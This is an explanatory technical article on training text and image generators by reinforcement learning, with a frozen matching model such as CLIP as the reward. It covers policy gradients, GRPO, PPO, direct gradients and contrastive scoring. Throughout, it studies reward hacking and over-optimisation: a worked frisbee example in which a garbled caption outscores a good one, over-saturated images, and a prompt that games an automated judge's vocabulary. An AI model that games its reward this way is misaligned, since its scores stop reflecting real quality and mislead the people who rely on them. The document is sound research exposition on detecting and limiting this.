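# Training a generator with a frozen matching model as its reward

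## What a matching model is, and how its score becomes a reward

A matching model is a neural network that takes a pair of items and returns a score for how well they fit together. The pair may be an image and a caption, a sentence and its paraphrase, or an answer and a reference answer. Search systems use these models to rank results. Researchers also use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model samples outputs and the rewards determine which of them become more likely in future. The model being trained is the generator, also called the policy in reinforcement learning. It produces text or images by sampling, so one prompt can lead to many different outputs.

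In each training step, the generator receives an input $x$, such as a photograph, and samples an output $y$, such as a caption. The matching model takes the photograph and caption together and returns a score $s(x,y)$. An update rule then adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring captions more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The matching model is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change during training.

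The score is a proxy reward, which stands in for the quality that people want but can differ from it. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) writes the proxy and true rewards as separate functions of the same input and output. Wahi notes that the true reward is an idealisation, which in practice has to be approximated with independently written tests or expert review. The best such approximation in an experiment is the gold reward, which is used to check the generator but not to train it.

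To know how far training has moved the generator, one needs a fixed point to measure from. That is the reference model, a copy of the generator saved, as a rule, just before reinforcement learning begins. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \pi(y|x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$$

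Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the current generator gives to output $y$ for input $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The divergence is the average, over outputs sampled from the current generator, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero if nothing has changed, and large when the generator regularly produces outputs that the reference model would almost never have produced. Wahi notes that a standard language model gives every allowed finite sequence some positive probability, so nonsense is always possible, though rare. Many training set-ups subtract $\beta$ times the divergence from the reward, where $\beta$ is a weight that the experimenter chooses. This is the KL penalty, which Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on language-model training, describes as the main practical way to avoid optimising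 a proxy too hard.

### How a scorer computes the match

Many scorers consist of two encoders, one for each item, which turn the image and the caption into vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector for the image and $g(y)$ the vector for the caption. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, whose training data were 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned its cosine into a caption score without changing any of its weights. A cosine can in theory lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but theirs fell between roughly 0 and 0.4, so they set negative values to zero and multiplied the rest by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1.

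The meaning of such a score depends on how the encoders were trained. Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, used a two-encoder model with a contrastive training loss. The loss is zero only when an image's own caption scores at least 0.2 higher than the best-matching wrong caption in the batch, and the caption's own image scores at least 0.2 higher than the best-matching wrong image. The wrong captions are ones people wrote for other images, so they are proper sentences about the wrong thing. Training never includes scrambled sentences about the right thing, so it does little to teach the encoders to give them low scores.

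Other scorers use a single network that takes in both items at once and outputs a probability that they match. Such a network can weigh each word of a caption against each region of an image, whereas two encoders squeeze each item into one vector before any comparison takes place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, built both designs on the same vision-language model. Their single network receives the pair with an instruction to answer yes or no, and the score is

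$$s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(\mathrm{logit}(\text{yes})-\mathrm{logit}(\text{no})\big)$$

A logit is the raw number that the network assigns to a word before converting it into a probability, and the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula gives the probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers. When the 2-billion-parameter network reordered the top 100 results from separate encoders of the same size, the score on a benchmark of document pages rose from 52.9 to 60.8, but the image retrieval score fell from 74.8 to 74.0. For search, separate encoders need much less computation because they can reuse one stored vector for every later query. Much of that saving disappears when training a generator, which keeps producing new outputs to encode.

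When a question has a known answer, the scorer can be a verifier, which compares the generator's answer with a reference answer. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) writes the reward as $r(x,a,y)$, where the reference answer $a$ is an input alongside the prompt and the response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a set-up in which the output is either 0 or 1. Many verifiers are ordinary programs that extract the final answer, tidy its format and test it against the reference with string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. A crude one may reject "0.5" because the reference has "1/2". A language model can make the comparison instead. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes models fine-tuned to judge whether two answers are equivalent from general-purpose models prompted to do so. A reward of 0 or 1 does not show how close a wrong answer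 was, and someone must supply a reference for every training question, whereas an image–caption scorer needs only the image.

### Why reward a match

The older way to score generated text automatically is to count the words and short phrases it shares with a human-written reference. *Paraphrase Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how this fails. The input is "how far is Earth from Sun", the generator's paraphrase is "what is the distance between Sun and Earth", and the reference is "how many miles is it from Earth to Sun". The paraphrase is correct, but it shares only "is", "Earth" and "Sun" with the reference, and no pair of adjacent words, so it scores very low on ROUGE, a standard overlap measure. Hessel and colleagues point out the opposite error, in which overlap measures favour any caption made of familiar words, whether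 or not it suits the picture.

A matching model can give credit for meaning, and there is some evidence that it does. Hessel and colleagues compared several measures with 17,000 expert ratings of captions, using Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree (scaled here so that 100 is full agreement and 0 is none). CLIPScore reached 51.2 without using any reference captions, while CIDEr and BLEU-4, two overlap measures that used several references, reached 43.9 and 30.8. CLIPScore's result is better but still far from full agreement. The ratings also date from 2013, years before CLIP existed, so none of the captions came from a generator trained to raise CLIPScore. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well CLIPScore would agree with experts on captions from such a generator.

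Asking people directly would avoid the proxy, but Luo and colleagues describe human feedback as costly and very slow to collect. The reinforcement learning phase of their own training run made 20 passes over 113,287 images, which comes to more than two million captions at one sampled caption per image. CLIPScore handles about 4,000 image–caption pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card, so it would score that many in under ten hours. The expense of human feedback is a problem even for researchers who only want to measure quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human labels for their experiments, so their gold reward came from a large reward model trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer.

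### A scorer that stays fixed

This setup resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce outputs that a second network, the discriminator, scores highly. In a GAN, however, the discriminator also trains between the generator's updates, using real examples and fresh outputs labelled as fakes. If the generator starts producing nonsense that scores well, that nonsense soon appears among the fakes and its score tends to drop. A frozen matching model gets no such correction, so any flaw it has at the start remains throughout training, and the generator may find it at any step.

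Li and colleagues tried both arrangements in their paraphrase study. In one version, they trained the matching model on labelled pairs of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, then used it as the reward. In the other, they updated the generator and matching model in turn, training the matching model to rank a human paraphrase above the generator's latest attempt. The second version has the advantage of needing no labelled non-paraphrases, but the same sentence can earn a different score later in the run. A common way to steady training is to subtract a running average of past rewards. Li and colleagues judged this unstable with a scorer that keeps changing, so they used each output's rank within its batch instead.

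A frozen scorer gives the same output the same score throughout training, so a rising average score reflects a change in the generator, though not necessarily an improvement.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is training past the point where true quality starts to fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Typically, both rise until then. Gao and colleagues use the term for fixed, learned scorers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to strong optimisation, which pushes the generator towards outputs that were scarce in the scorer's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimised generator does get better at the proxy, on new prompts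 as well as old ones, and that the problem is what the proxy measures. Running the same scorer on a new set of images would therefore not reveal over-optimisation.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the scorer rather than by improving the output. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator using a CLIP-based scorer of human preference as the reward. The pictures drifted towards garish, over-saturated colour, which the scorer rewarded.

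Hacking and over-optimisation often occur together, but hacking is a way of earning a higher score, while over-optimisation is a pattern in how training progresses. Wahi reports a case of hacking without any decline. A revised prompt for a language model raised the model's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while its precision at identifying defects did not change. An exploit can also be present before training starts. Over-optimisation shows up in two curves, and an experimenter can establish it without knowing which flaw is responsible.

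Formal definitions of reward hacking differ substantially. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that it ranks one way and the true reward ranks the other. In the paper's example, the owner of a cleaning robot values three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. Only the ranking matters, so a scorer that gave every output the same undeserved bonus would do no harm. The paper also proves that if the set of policies includes every one that chooses at random among actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant. By that standard practically every useful scorer is hackable,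 which rules out a general guarantee but does not predict what a given training run will do.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which requires that the proxy was reasonable to begin with and that true reward ends up below some threshold. Both definitions are about outcomes, but anyone repairing a scorer also needs to know how the generator got its score, which is the reason to define hacking by its mechanism.

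### One image, three captions

In an invented example, the image is a photograph of a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach, and the generator can produce only three captions for it.

| Caption | Generator's probability | Proxy score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "a dog outdoors" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: "a brown dog leaping for a red frisbee on a beach" | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
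| C: "dog frisbee beach red dog leap frisbee sand" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The probabilities come from the generator before reinforcement learning, which is also the reference model. The proxy score comes from a frozen image–caption scorer. True quality is how careful human judges would rate the caption, and training never uses this rating. Caption A is vague, B is precise, and C is a garbled string of relevant words. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) shows a real caption like C, produced when CLIP similarity alone was the reward. It described an airport and ended in "motion position area motionn".

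Of captions A and B, the scorer ranks the precise one above the vague one, as people would, and its scores are close to theirs. Its one serious error is on a caption that the generator produces once in a hundred attempts, so someone who checked the scorer on a few dozen typical samples before training would probably conclude that it works.

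## Training a generator when the score cannot be differentiated

Neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from a final number to find how a small change in each parameter would alter it. This requires every step of the calculation to be differentiable. A caption generator's word probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, and the frozen scorer turns words into vectors and combines them through differentiable operations. But between the two, the training program uses the probabilities to pick one word, and that step is not differentiable.

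Suppose the program picks among the three frisbee captions by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. It outputs A below 0.60, B from 0.60 to 0.99, and C above that. If a small parameter change raises A's probability to 0.601, the output stays the same unless the random number fell between 0.600 and 0.601. The score of the sampled caption therefore stays constant as the parameter changes, except for occasional jumps. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation provides no signal for updating the parameter. Luo and colleagues faced this problem when they used a frozen image–caption model to reward captions.

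Some scorers add a second break in the gradient's path. A verifier that outputs 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. *ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) rewarded an image generator for producing small JPEG files, and file size also changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Policy-gradient methods avoid both breaks because they differentiate the logarithm of the generator's probabilities, not the process that produces the reward (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

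### Deriving the policy gradient

The derivation starts from the expected reward, which is the average score over everything the generator might output:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,s(x,y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. A single draw jumps, but $J$ is smooth, because a parameter change only shifts the weights in an average. The scorer is frozen, so each caption's score is a constant, and only the probabilities have a derivative:

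$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

No one can add this up over every possible caption. To estimate it from samples, one needs to turn it back into an average weighted by $\pi_\theta$. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Substituting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

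REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, samples a caption, scores it, and multiplies the score by the gradient of the caption's log-probability. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) describes this as treating the model's own samples as correct answers, each weighted by its reward. A caption's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the same score multiplies the gradient of each word's log-probability.

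### The three captions under exact updates

In the frisbee example, each caption can have its own logit $\ell_i$, which a softmax converts into a probability $p_i$. The policy gradient then simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \ell_i}=p_i\,(s_i-J)$$

The expected reward is 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.6615.

| Caption | Probability | Score minus expected reward | Gradient on logit |
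|---|---|---|---|
| A (vague) | 0.60 | −0.0615 | −0.037 |
| B (precise) | 0.39 | +0.0885 | +0.035 |
| C (garbled) | 0.01 | +0.2385 | +0.002 |

The garbled caption, C, scores furthest above the average, but its gradient is tiny because the generator hardly ever produces it. In a first small step, B gains about 150 times as much probability as C, so early training favours B, the genuine improvement.

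That changes if training continues. With exact updates and a step size of 1, B overtakes A after about six steps. C stays near 1% at first, then falls to about 0.3% as B becomes more likely. After more than a thousand steps, A and C are equally rare, at about 0.4% each. The expected reward is then 0.75, the same as B's score, so the update leaves B's logit unchanged, raises C's and lowers A's. The expected reward then rises above B's score, and training begins to replace B, the precise caption, with C, the garbled one. Average true quality has risen from 0.67 to about 0.80 by this point, but it ends near 0.10 if C takes over.

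The timing would differ in a real generator because its captions share parameters. B and C have several words in common, so raising the probability of one may also raise the probability of the other. Still, if the outputs that exploit the scorer are rare at first, exploitation tends to come late in training.

### Baselines and advantages

In practice, training has to estimate the gradient from a few samples. If the generator draws B, the gradient of B's log-probability with respect to the three logits is (−0.60, +0.61, −0.01), and multiplying by B's score of 0.75 gives (−0.45, +0.46, −0.01). This estimate points in the right direction, but drawing A would have raised A's logit by 0.24, even though A scores below average. Because every score here is positive, each update makes the drawn caption more likely, and only the average over many draws separates better captions from worse ones.

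Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score reduces this noise. Rennie and colleagues give the short proof that it does not bias the gradient, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The score minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. Rennie and colleagues introduced self-critical training, in which the baseline is the score of the generator's greedy output, produced by taking the most probable word at each position. This method requires one extra pass through the generator and compares each sample with the caption that the system would deliver in use.

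Caption A is the greedy output in the example, so its score is the baseline, and drawing B gives an advantage of 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The update to the logits is (−0.090, +0.092, −0.002), and a step size of 1 moves the probabilities to 0.556, 0.434 and 0.010. Drawing A now leaves the logits unchanged. Averaged over all three possible draws, these updates equal the exact gradient in the table, but the standard deviation of the update to B's logit falls from 0.34 to 0.05. The baseline does not correct the flaw in the scorer. The generator rarely draws C, but when it does, the advantage is 0.30 and C's logit rises by 0.30, more than three times the 0.092 that B's logit gains when B is drawn.

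*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) replaced the greedy baseline with the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image, which was faster and worked better. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses the average score of all the captions generated for an image, including the one being judged. If the samples are independent, including that caption shrinks the expected gradient slightly without changing its direction.

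Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) goes a step further and divides by the spread. It samples $G$ outputs for one prompt and gives output $i$ the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\mathrm{mean}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1,\dots,s_G)}$$

Suppose a group of four contains A three times and B once. B's advantage is +1.73 and each A's is −0.58. If C replaces one of the As, C gets +1.51 and B drops to +0.30, so a single garbled caption gets most of the positive advantage. The division also makes the advantages in a group whose scores differ by 0.001 as large as those in a group whose scores differ by 0.15, which is a problem if the scorer's small differences are mostly noise. With a 0-or-1 verifier, a group that is all right or all wrong produces no signal.

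Tighkhorshid and colleagues instead normalise over a whole batch of different prompts. This is reasonable here because each image is scored against its own reference image, which makes scores comparable across prompts. They also clip advantages to between -5 and 5 so that one extreme score cannot dominate an update.

### Clipping the update

Sampling is expensive, so it helps to make several updates from one batch. The trouble is that after the first update the samples come from an outdated generator. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) handles this with the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an output, and it maximises

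$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)}$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$ and a positive advantage, the objective becomes flat once B's probability has risen from 0.39 to 0.468, and this sample then stops contributing to the gradient. An output with a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth. GRPO normally uses the same clipping.

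Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, adopted PPO for text because plain policy gradients were too noisy. They attributed much of the noise to a scorer that kept changing during training, which a frozen scorer does not do. Tighkhorshid and colleagues trained all the weights of an image generator with two clipping limits. FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better, was 29.8 with $\epsilon=10^{-3}$ and 22.2 with $\epsilon=10^{-4}$. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the limit made little difference (20.0 against 19.0). Each figure averages only two runs, so the difference in sensitivity is more reliable than the exact gaps.

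Clipping can also fail without any obvious sign. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a diagnosis, called GRPO-Guard, that the average ratio in image training drifts below 1 while the clipping range stays centred on 1. Even when clipping works, it only limits each round of updates, so a long run can still move the model any distance from its starting point. Many set-ups add a KL penalty for this reason.

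### One reward for a whole output

A matching model scores a finished caption as a whole, so one wrong colour lowers the score that every other word receives. One remedy is a rollout, in which the program stops after a given word, has the generator complete the caption from there, and scores the result. Comparing the scores of completions with and without that word estimates its contribution. Longer captions require more computation, since a ten-word caption needs about ten extra completions, each with its own call to the scorer.

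Rennie and colleagues tried a separate baseline for each word. They kept the sampled words before it, completed the caption greedily, and used that caption's score as the baseline. They also tried using greedy completions to estimate the reward itself. Neither brought a significant gain over a single greedy baseline for the whole caption. This is a good reason to start with one reward at the end when captions are short, although long texts may be different. TextGAIL (Wu and colleagues) also gave one reward per text, and it clearly beat ordinary training on image captions but not on news text. Wu and colleagues suspected that the greater length made the rewards less useful, but they did not test this separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI* (Cao, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) lists sparse rewards and long-term credit assignment among the field's open difficulties.

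### Gumbel-softmax and best-of-n

Another approach is to make the choice of word itself smooth. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation adds random noise $g_i$ to each word's logit and applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$:

$$\tilde w_i=\frac{\exp\big((\ell_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\ell_j+g_j)/\tau\big)},\qquad g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$$

Each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, nearly all the weight lands on one word, chosen with the probability the generator assigns to it. At higher temperatures the result is a blend, such as 0.7 of "dog" and 0.3 of "puppy", and the scorer receives the word vectors mixed in the same proportions. Because the blend varies smoothly with the logits, ordinary backpropagation can run from the score into the generator.

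The scorer was not trained on such blends, so the generator may learn blends that score well but correspond to no real sentence. Lowering the temperature reduces this mismatch but makes the gradients erratic. The scorer must also be differentiable and accept the generator's vocabulary, but off-the-shelf matching models often don't accept it. The method suits short texts when the scorer is built to share the generator's vocabulary. Luo and colleagues mention its use in captioning and visual dialogue but chose REINFORCE for their own work.

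Best-of-$n$ does not use gradients. The generator produces $n$ outputs, the scorer ranks them, and the system keeps the top one. This works with any scorer and leaves the generator unchanged, so it suits a model whose weights are unavailable, or a quick trial of a scorer before training. But every request requires $n$ generations.

Best-of-$n$ sampling is also open to exploitation. In the frisbee example, best-of-4 returns C only 4% of the time, and average true quality rises from 0.67 to 0.75. With 64 samples, it returns C 47% of the time ($1-0.99^{64}$), and average true quality falls to 0.47 while the average score reaches 0.82. To avoid generating $n$ samples for every request, one can train the generator on its own high-scoring outputs. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes repeated rounds of this as a simple kind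 of reinforcement learning.

### Sending the gradient through an image generator

Images consist of continuous pixel values, so they avoid the problem of discrete words. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over a series of steps, each a smooth function of the model's parameters. If the scorer is also differentiable, the gradient can pass from the score through the pixels and back into the generator.

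Clark and colleagues call their version of this DRaFT. Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory, so they trained only small added weight matrices and recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. They then found that backpropagating through only the last step worked better. On HPSv2, a CLIP-based scorer of human preference, the original model averaged 0.270, training through all 50 steps reached 0.303, and training through only the last step reached 0.347. This is probably because gradients explode as they pass back through more steps. An earlier method, ReFL, stops sampling at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump, and backpropagates from the score of that prediction.

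Direct gradients are attractive because they speed up training. DRaFT raised the score of an aesthetic rating model more than 200 times faster than a policy-gradient method. A policy gradient uses only the images' scores, while the scorer's gradient gives a direction of improvement for every pixel. Direct gradients therefore suit continuous outputs and differentiable scorers when computing time is limited. They cannot be applied directly to JPEG file size, which is not differentiable, but Clark and colleagues built a differentiable approximation of JPEG compression and trained on that.

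### Do direct gradients make exploitation easier?

Policy gradients are plausibly less prone to exploiting a scorer's flaws than direct reward training. An adversarial attack on an image classifier uses the classifier's gradient to find imperceptible pixel changes that alter its answer. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that direct reward training does something similar to a scorer. With a policy gradient, the generator has to produce an exploit by chance before training can reinforce it. Tighkhorshid and colleagues add that random sampling smooths out irregularities in the scorer, since a narrow spike in the score adds little to an average over noisy images.

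But they also point out that, with the same noisy sampling process, the two methods estimate the same gradient on average. So the smoothing comes from the noise, and direct backpropagation through a noisy sampler would benefit from it too. The policy gradient's remaining advantages are that it learns more slowly and often clips its updates, which may only delay exploitation of the reward. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work for the hypothesis that direct gradients are more vulnerable to exploitation, and in their own reinforcement learning runs the generator exploited a wide range of rewards.

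While training with DRaFT on HPSv2, Kim and Sim measured the sharpness of the reward, meaning how far the score drops after a small, worst-case change to the image. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, two preference scorers kept out of training. This is weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that drift steadily during a run will correlate. In a more convincing test, they took the gradient at a slightly worsened copy of each image and of the generator's weights, so that narrow spikes in the score had less influence. The held-out scores then improved alongside HPSv2 instead of falling, even though the frozen scorer was the same. This supports the idea that sharp gradients cause exploitation, but the experiment did not compare direct gradients with policy gradients.

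Tighkhorshid and colleagues did make that comparison, using the same reward, starting model and training budget. They trained a generator to match a slower model's images, using the similarity between vectors from frozen encoders as the reward.

| Data and reward | Policy gradient (PPO), FID | Direct backpropagation, FID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-64, CLIP only | 18.8 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-64, four encoders | 18.6 | 19.8 |
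| COCO, CLIP only | 27.4 | 31.8 |
| COCO, four encoders | 26.4 | 29.6 |

The policy gradient has the better FID in every row, although the four-encoder gap on ImageNet-64 is smaller than the variation between its own runs. The direct method also used noise-free sampling and a shortened backward pass, so the choice of gradient may not explain the whole difference. A better FID after a fixed budget does not show that the policy gradient led to less exploitation. A fairer test would compare image quality at equal reward scores, since a method that raises the reward faster will sooner reach scores where exploitation occurs. For now, the evidence gives reason to expect exploitation earlier with direct gradients, but not to treat policy gradients as safe.

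### Restoring randomness in flow-matching models

Many recent image generators use flow matching. The model learns a velocity $v_\theta$ that carries pure noise at time $t=1$ to a finished image at $t=0$, and sampling follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

$$dz_t=v_\theta(z_t,t)\,dt$$

where $z_t$ is the partly formed image. The only randomness is in the starting noise, which blocks the usual policy gradient. Each step leads to a single next state, so after any change to the parameters the old next state has essentially no chance of occurring, and the ratio that PPO and GRPO rely on breaks down. One could instead compute the probability density of the flow, but that is expensive. Exploration suffers too, because the generator never tries a different continuation from the same half-formed image.

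Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this by replacing the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which adds fresh noise throughout:

$$dz_t=\left[v_\theta(z_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(z_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(z_t,t)\big)\right]dt+\sigma_t\,dw$$

Here $dw$ is a small random Gaussian increment and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Adding noise alone would leave the images grainy, and the extra term in the brackets corrects for this. The quantity $z_t+(1-t)v_\theta$ is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image, so no extra network is needed. Since $t$ runs from 1 down to 0, $dt$ is negative, and the term removes a little of that estimated noise to offset the noise being added. The distribution of images at each moment then matches the original ODE's, apart from errors from taking finite steps.

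Each step now draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$, so its log-probability is easy to compute and differentiate:

$$\log\pi_\theta(z_{t+\Delta t}|z_t)=-\frac{\lVert z_{t+\Delta t}-\mu_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2|\Delta t|}+\text{constant}$$

To save time, Liu, Liu and colleagues sampled training images in 10 steps and returned to the usual 40 after training. The rougher images were still good enough for ranking.

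All the steps of a trajectory receive the same final reward, which creates the same credit problem as the ten-word caption. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) argues that rewarding every step equally encourages reward hacking, because early steps set the layout and late steps set the detail. Liu, He and Li survey several remedies. DenseGRPO predicts the finished image at every step and rewards the change in its score. G²RPO adds noise at one randomly chosen step and keeps the rest deterministic, so that differences in reward can be attributed to that step. MixGRPO limits the noise to a window that slides along the trajectory, and a faster variant cuts training time by 71%.

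Other methods keep the sampler deterministic and give up the step-by-step policy gradient. They generate finished images, score them, add noise to them again, and train the model to favour reconstructing the high-scoring ones. Liu, He and Li report that DiffusionNFT, one such method, was 25 times more efficient than Flow-GRPO. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) places its method in this family and notes that such methods can use faster ODE samplers during training. Flow-matching models can therefore learn from rewards without the conversion to an SDE that the step-by-step policy gradient requires.

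### Generators that need only a few steps

Some image models compress generation into about four steps, which reduces the compute needed for both sampling and training. Until recently, most reward training for these models relied on direct gradients, which excluded non-differentiable rewards such as object counts. One solution is to train a differentiable surrogate model to imitate the real reward. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an early example, LaSRO, which learns a surrogate for models that generate in one or two steps.

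In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed the idea for four-step generators. They first tried adding a standard diffusion reinforcement learning loss to the generator's training, but the images came out blurry. They explain that such losses amount to weighted denoising, and that a model with only a few denoising steps tends to average over possible images. In each round of their own method, the generator produces a group of images for a prompt, and the real scorer gives each one a score. A surrogate built from a diffusion model then learns to rank the above-average images over the rest at every generation step. Finally, the generator follows the surrogate's gradient, with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

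A deterministic sampler helps because each half-formed image then leads to exactly one finished image, and so to one score. Adding noise to the sampler made training slower and the results worse.

On GenEval, a benchmark that checks objects, counts, colours and positions, accuracy rose from 61% to 92% with four network evaluations per image. The original model scored 63% with 80 evaluations. Five quality and preference scores not used in training held steady or rose, so there was no sign that the generator had gained accuracy at the expense of image quality. Freezing the surrogate slowed progress and lowered the final score. Constantly retraining the surrogate probably helps for the same reason it helps in a GAN, but it corrects only the surrogate's own errors, so the surrogate will still learn any flaw in the real scorer.

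The ordinary policy gradient can work for short samplers. Tighkhorshid and colleagues used PPO with five and eight steps, and their five-step generator improved FID on COCO from 31.5 to 26.4. They found PPO better suited to a few steps than to one, because more steps leave more room to explore. They also added rewards for JPEG file size and for sharp edges, neither of which has a usable gradient, and the images changed in the intended directions. That test used only two prompts, with one random seed each, and did not measure how much the added rewards reduced image quality.

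## Choosing a scorer and testing it before training

In the frisbee example, the scorer's one serious error was rating a garbled list of relevant words above a good sentence. Scorers like CLIP are prone to this error because of their training loss.

### What a contrastive score measures

CLIP's training loss, InfoNCE, turns matching into a multiple-choice problem. One image $x$ comes with $N$ captions. One of them is the image's own, a draw from $p(y|x)$, the distribution of captions that people write for that image. The rest are draws from $p(y)$, the distribution of captions across the whole dataset. A softmax converts the $N$ scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the image's own caption, $y_i$:

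$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s(x,y_j)}}\right]$$

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out which scores minimise this loss. It is the usual loss for a classifier, so it is lowest when the softmax gives each caption its true probability of being the image's own. If that caption is number $i$, the likelihood of the batch is $p(y_i|x)$ times $p(y_l)$ for every other caption $l$. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all $N$ candidates, and cancelling the common factors, gives

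$$P(i\,|\,x,\text{batch})=\frac{p(y_i|x)/p(y_i)}{\sum_{j}p(y_j|x)/p(y_j)}$$

The softmax matches this when

$$s^*(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ can take any value, because adding the same number to every caption's score leaves the softmax unchanged. *OODBench* (2026) notes that it cannot change the ranking of captions for one image. Subtracting the average reward of other captions for the same image also cancels it. $c(x)$ could matter if training normalises rewards over a batch of different images. However, CLIP also learns to pick the right image for each caption, and *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) shows that the ideal score for this two-way loss has a single constant in place of $c(x)$.

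The logarithm measures how much more common a caption is for this image than in general. Suppose "a dog outdoors" makes up one in 100,000 captions overall and one in 1,000 captions for photographs like the one on the beach. The ratio is 100, and its logarithm is 4.6. Suppose the precise caption makes up one in 10 billion captions overall and one in 100,000 for this photograph. The ratio is 100,000, and its logarithm is 11.5. People would write the vague caption for this photograph 100 times more often, but the precise one scores higher because it is more distinctive.

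Fluency drops out of the ratio. If scrambling the precise caption makes it a million times rarer, both for this photograph and in general, the two factors cancel and the score stays at 11.5. Any extra word that narrows down the photograph, such as "sand", then puts the scrambled version ahead. Bayes' rule shows the same thing another way:

$$\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y)}=\frac{p(x|y)}{p(x)}$$

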